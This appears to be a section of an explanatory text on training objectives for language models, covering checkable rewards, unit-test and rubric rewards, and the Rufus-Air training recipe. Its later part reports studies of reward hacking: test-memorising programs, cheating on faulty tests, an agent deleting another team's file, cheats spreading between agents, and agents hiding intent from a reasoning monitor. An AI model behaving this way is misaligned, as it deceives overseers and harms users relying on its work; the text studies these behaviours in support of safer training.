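The studies don't establish a general ranking of the four sources, because no study varied all four independently and compared their effects on the same measure. The sources also overlap. WildChat's many refusals came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. A developer who uses WildChat for SFT may therefore pass on the judgements of OpenAI's labellers to a new model without collecting any preference comparisons.

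## Why do developers still write explicit rewards?

Preference learning spread because good behaviour is often hard to put into a formula. But on some tasks a program can check whether a system has succeeded, for example by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running tests on its code. Language-model developers have returned to written rewards for such tasks, and some now train a single model on both preferences and written rewards.

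### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics, a verifiable reward needs a problem, a reference answer and a fixed format. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal, and compares it with the reference. A match receives a reward of 1 and anything else receives 0. The program does not check the working, so a correct answer receives the full reward even if the policy reached it through two errors that cancel out.

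Training often uses GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average for the same problem. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and the policy gets 4 of 16 answers right, the average reward is 0.25. A correct answer is then 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The policy learns nothing from a problem when all its answers earn the same reward, so developers look for problems that it solves only some of the time.

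The Chinese company DeepSeek used explicit rewards to train its reasoning model R1. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of post-training, an early version called R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned entirely from rules that checked whether an answer was right and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company avoided a learned reward model for reasoning because such a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and the policy may find shortcuts. A rule that compares the final number with the correct one gives the same result regardless of the reasoning before it.

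Rewarding accuracy alone was not enough, however. DeepSeek also rewarded the full R1 model for keeping to one language, which a check of the final answer would not measure. In the last stage of training, it added preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek acknowledges that a reliable reward model is inherently difficult to build for some tasks, but no simple rule covers those tasks either.

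Automatic checks also let developers give a model far more feedback. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model in eight stages. In the competitive programming stage, the team sampled up to 8,192 programs at a time and ran tests on each. At five minutes per program, a person would need about 683 hours to review a batch of that size.

### A unit-test reward, worked through

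Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A developer writes three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [1, 2, 3, 4] should give 2.5. As in the Amazon team's coding stage, a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Reward | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts a copy of the list and averages the middle two numbers when needed | 1 | The right median |
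| Sorts a copy and always takes a single middle number | 0 | The right median for lists of odd length |
| Stores the answers to the three tests | 1 | Nothing useful for other lists |
| Finds the right median but reorders the user's own list | 1 | The right median and possibly a bug elsewhere |

The second program is nearly right but gets no more reward than a program that crashes. The fourth could break other software that depends on the order of the list, and none of the tests checks the list afterwards. The tests also don't cover speed, readability or what the function should do with an empty list. A developer can add a test for each of these, but only if they think of it.

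Hidden tests help catch programs that have only memorised the answers to the visible tests, since these programs usually fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, sets aside a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The program that reorders the list would still pass, unless a hidden test checked for reordering.

A faulty test does more damage, because correct code earns 0 and code that matches the mistake earns 1. Chang and colleagues kept only coding problems for which another language model had passed the tests at least once. This filter removes problems with impossible tests, but it could keep a faulty test if the other model had passed it with incorrect code.

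### Written standards that a model applies

A rubric, which is a list of conditions that an answer should meet, extends written rewards to tasks that no program can fully check. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user mentions a shellfish allergy early in a conversation and later asks for dishes. A Python function can count the paragraphs in the answer, but a language model has to judge whether the dishes contain shellfish. An answer earned reward only if it met every condition in its rubric.

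The choice of conditions had a large effect. When Chang and colleagues included optional content in the conditions, with around ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible. With only necessary conditions, responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training. The score on a test of instructions spread over several turns rose from 31.1 to 55.8.

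In constitutional methods, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write general principles, for example that an answer should be honest and should not help anyone cause harm. A language model reads a principle and two answers, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices become preference pairs, and the rest of the training can proceed as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a policy gives two answers to a medical question, and both cite studies that don't exist. A model that compares them under a principle of honesty still has to choose one, perhaps the answer with fewer invented studies, unless the developer allows ties. A rubric that forbids invented citations gives both answers 0. This sets a minimum standard, but the equal scores give the policy no direction for improvement, which a comparison can provide.

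In both methods, someone writes the standard in words and a model interprets that standard when judging each answer. Developers also delegate some of the writing to models. Chang and colleagues wrote single instructions by hand, but used a language model to combine them into harder prompts and write the Python checks. The developer still must choose the principles or conditions and decide what happens when they conflict. The judging model may also have biases, such as the preference for agreeable answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in language models.

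### Training on rubrics for good character

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested rubric rewards for broad qualities such as truthfulness and caution. They described 15 traits and 12 subject areas, and had a language model generate a realistic conversation for a given trait and area, with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user drafting a health article can't find a study that the chatbot cited earlier. The criteria require the chatbot to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing sources and offer only statements the user can check.

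The researchers trained two models with the same amount of compute. One used OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data throughout, and the other replaced 5% of it with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and related behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and its declines were significant on three. It also cheated less on benchmarks of reward hacking, including a variant of *EvilGenie*.

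Direct overlap between the training topics and the tests doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers restricted the 5% to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

This is good evidence that a small amount of rubric training can affect behaviour well beyond its subject matter. It doesn't show that rubrics work better than a preference-trained reward model. The baseline model didn't train on these conversations at all, so the benefit could come from the conversations rather than the form of the reward. A direct test would train a third model on the same conversations, using scores from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers.

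### How Rufus-Air combines checks and preferences

The Amazon recipe uses nearly every kind of objective described so far. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in this order.

| Stage | What training rewards | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | No reward; the model imitates 9 million examples | – |
| Reasoning | A correct final answer | Answer matching and puzzle checkers |
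| Coding | Passing every selected test | Running the program |
| Instruction following | Meeting every condition in a rubric | Python checks and a language model |
| General tool use | Leaving a database in the required state | A written check |
| Coding agent | Completing a software task | The task's tests |
| Search agent | A correct answer found by searching | A language model with the reference answer, plus written rules |
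| RLHF | A high score from a reward model | A model trained on preferences, plus a length penalty |

Chang and colleagues generally started with the rewards hardest to exploit, so that the policy would spend less time training on weaker ones. Instruction following came early even though a language model judged it, because the policy could already do much of what the judge rewarded and had little to gain from exploiting it. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full controlled tests.

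The team designed the reward for the search stage by trial and error, as designers of driving rewards do. They first gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required box, then removed it because the policy collected the bonus by guessing without searching. They then required at least two successful uses of a tool, reduced the reward for badly formed requests, and subtracted 0.1 if the policy ran out of time without answering. A policy can still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the team checks its records for this.

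The judge's noisy scores also required a change to the optimiser. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. With 16 answers, a lone success that scores 1 point above the rest gets a weight of 3.75, and so does a lone answer that scores only 0.1 above. A small inconsistency in the judge's marking could therefore count as much as a real success. Without this division, the success rate on new questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% at successive checks, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the standard method.

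### Why the recipe ends with preferences

After seven stages of training, answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no stage had explicitly checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content. No program can measure usefulness, harmfulness or coherence well, so the team used an existing reward model trained on preferences. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Other monitored scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

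Creative writing remained the only reported benchmark on which Rufus-Air did worse than GLM-4.5-Air, the official model from the same base. GLM-4.5-Air won 60.3% of the time. Chang and colleagues haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

The team chose the length penalty by hand. It reduces the score of an overlong answer only if that score is positive. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so which overlong answers are penalized depends partly on where zero was set. Preferred answers in the HH-RLHF dataset averaged −4.23 on this reward model, and an answer with that score would not be penalized at any length. The policy's own answers may well score higher.

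The choice of prompts mattered even though the team ignored the datasets' preference labels and scored only newly generated answers. Training on all of HH-RLHF's prompts noticeably weakened coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, which cut the set from 112,052 to 75,815 examples, and used the remaining prompts for the final model. HelpSteer3 covers more varied tasks, but answers to its prompts were hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly during training, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable because their answers were also hard to score reliably.

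These results suggest that a preference-trained reward model can improve general answers at the end of training, but can damage skills learned from earlier checks if developers apply it to tasks it can't score reliably.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some rates in the table come from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

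| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using. The low rates among the top agents suggest that capable agents don't inevitably cheat often, but the figures can't show which part of training makes the difference. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test for cheating, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

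Measuring cheating requires a written standard too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model searches the records of each run for such cases. Because it may miss some, the institute treats its reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and their instructions forbade cheating on it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

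With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents working alone saw a single sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't see it. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

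Catching cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted or rejected, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

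Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so these rates can't be generalised to ordinary programming. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the agents copied behaviour from the record without any training. If a developer used the same tests as a training reward, only cheating would be rewarded on these problems, and training would reinforce it. NIST, the US standards agency, says more generally that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that receive a high reward.

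### Choosing an objective for a task

The case for a written check is strongest when it covers nearly everything that matters. On a competition problem with a known answer, people's opinions add little, and labellers might prefer a confident wrong solution. A written check is also easier to inspect and correct than a learned reward. The Amazon team, for example, removed the bonus for boxed answers.

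Preferences are more useful when people can recognise a good result but can't write a test for it. Most people can tell which of two letters of condolence is kinder, but a written rule for kindness would probably reward a few stock phrases. People can also reject an answer for a fault that nobody listed in advance. A programmer comparing functions that compute a median might notice that one of them reorders the user's list. Mistakes in these judgements often do little harm, since the result may only be a slightly dull letter.

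Neither preferences nor explicit rewards work well alone on a long research report or a large change to a program. Labellers who can't verify the details may judge by polish, and automatic tests cover only part of the work. A rubric can divide the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether each cited source exists and supports the claim. Rubrics work best when experts write them, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. They still won't catch a serious error that none of the questions cover.

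When errors are costly, the developer also has to decide how heavily to punish them. Under a reward of 1 or 0, an agent that gets caught cheating earns 0, the same as one that fails honestly. An agent that can't solve the task therefore loses nothing by trying to cheat. Suppose a cheat escapes detection with probability p and then earns 1, while a detected cheat earns −c. Cheating is worse than honest failure only if

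p − (1 − p)c < 0, so c > p / (1 − p)

A penalty above 0.11 is enough to deter cheating if the monitor misses one cheat in ten, but it must exceed 9 if the monitor misses nine in ten. Developers rarely know the miss rate, and harsh penalties triggered by false alarms could teach an agent to avoid legitimate actions. Vaid also cites research in which a developer added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

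Comparisons don't solve this problem, because a run that destroys important data loses only one comparison, just as each of the faster car's crashes does. A developer can remove the agent's permission to take such harmful actions, or require a person's approval each time, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on how well the agent learned its objective.
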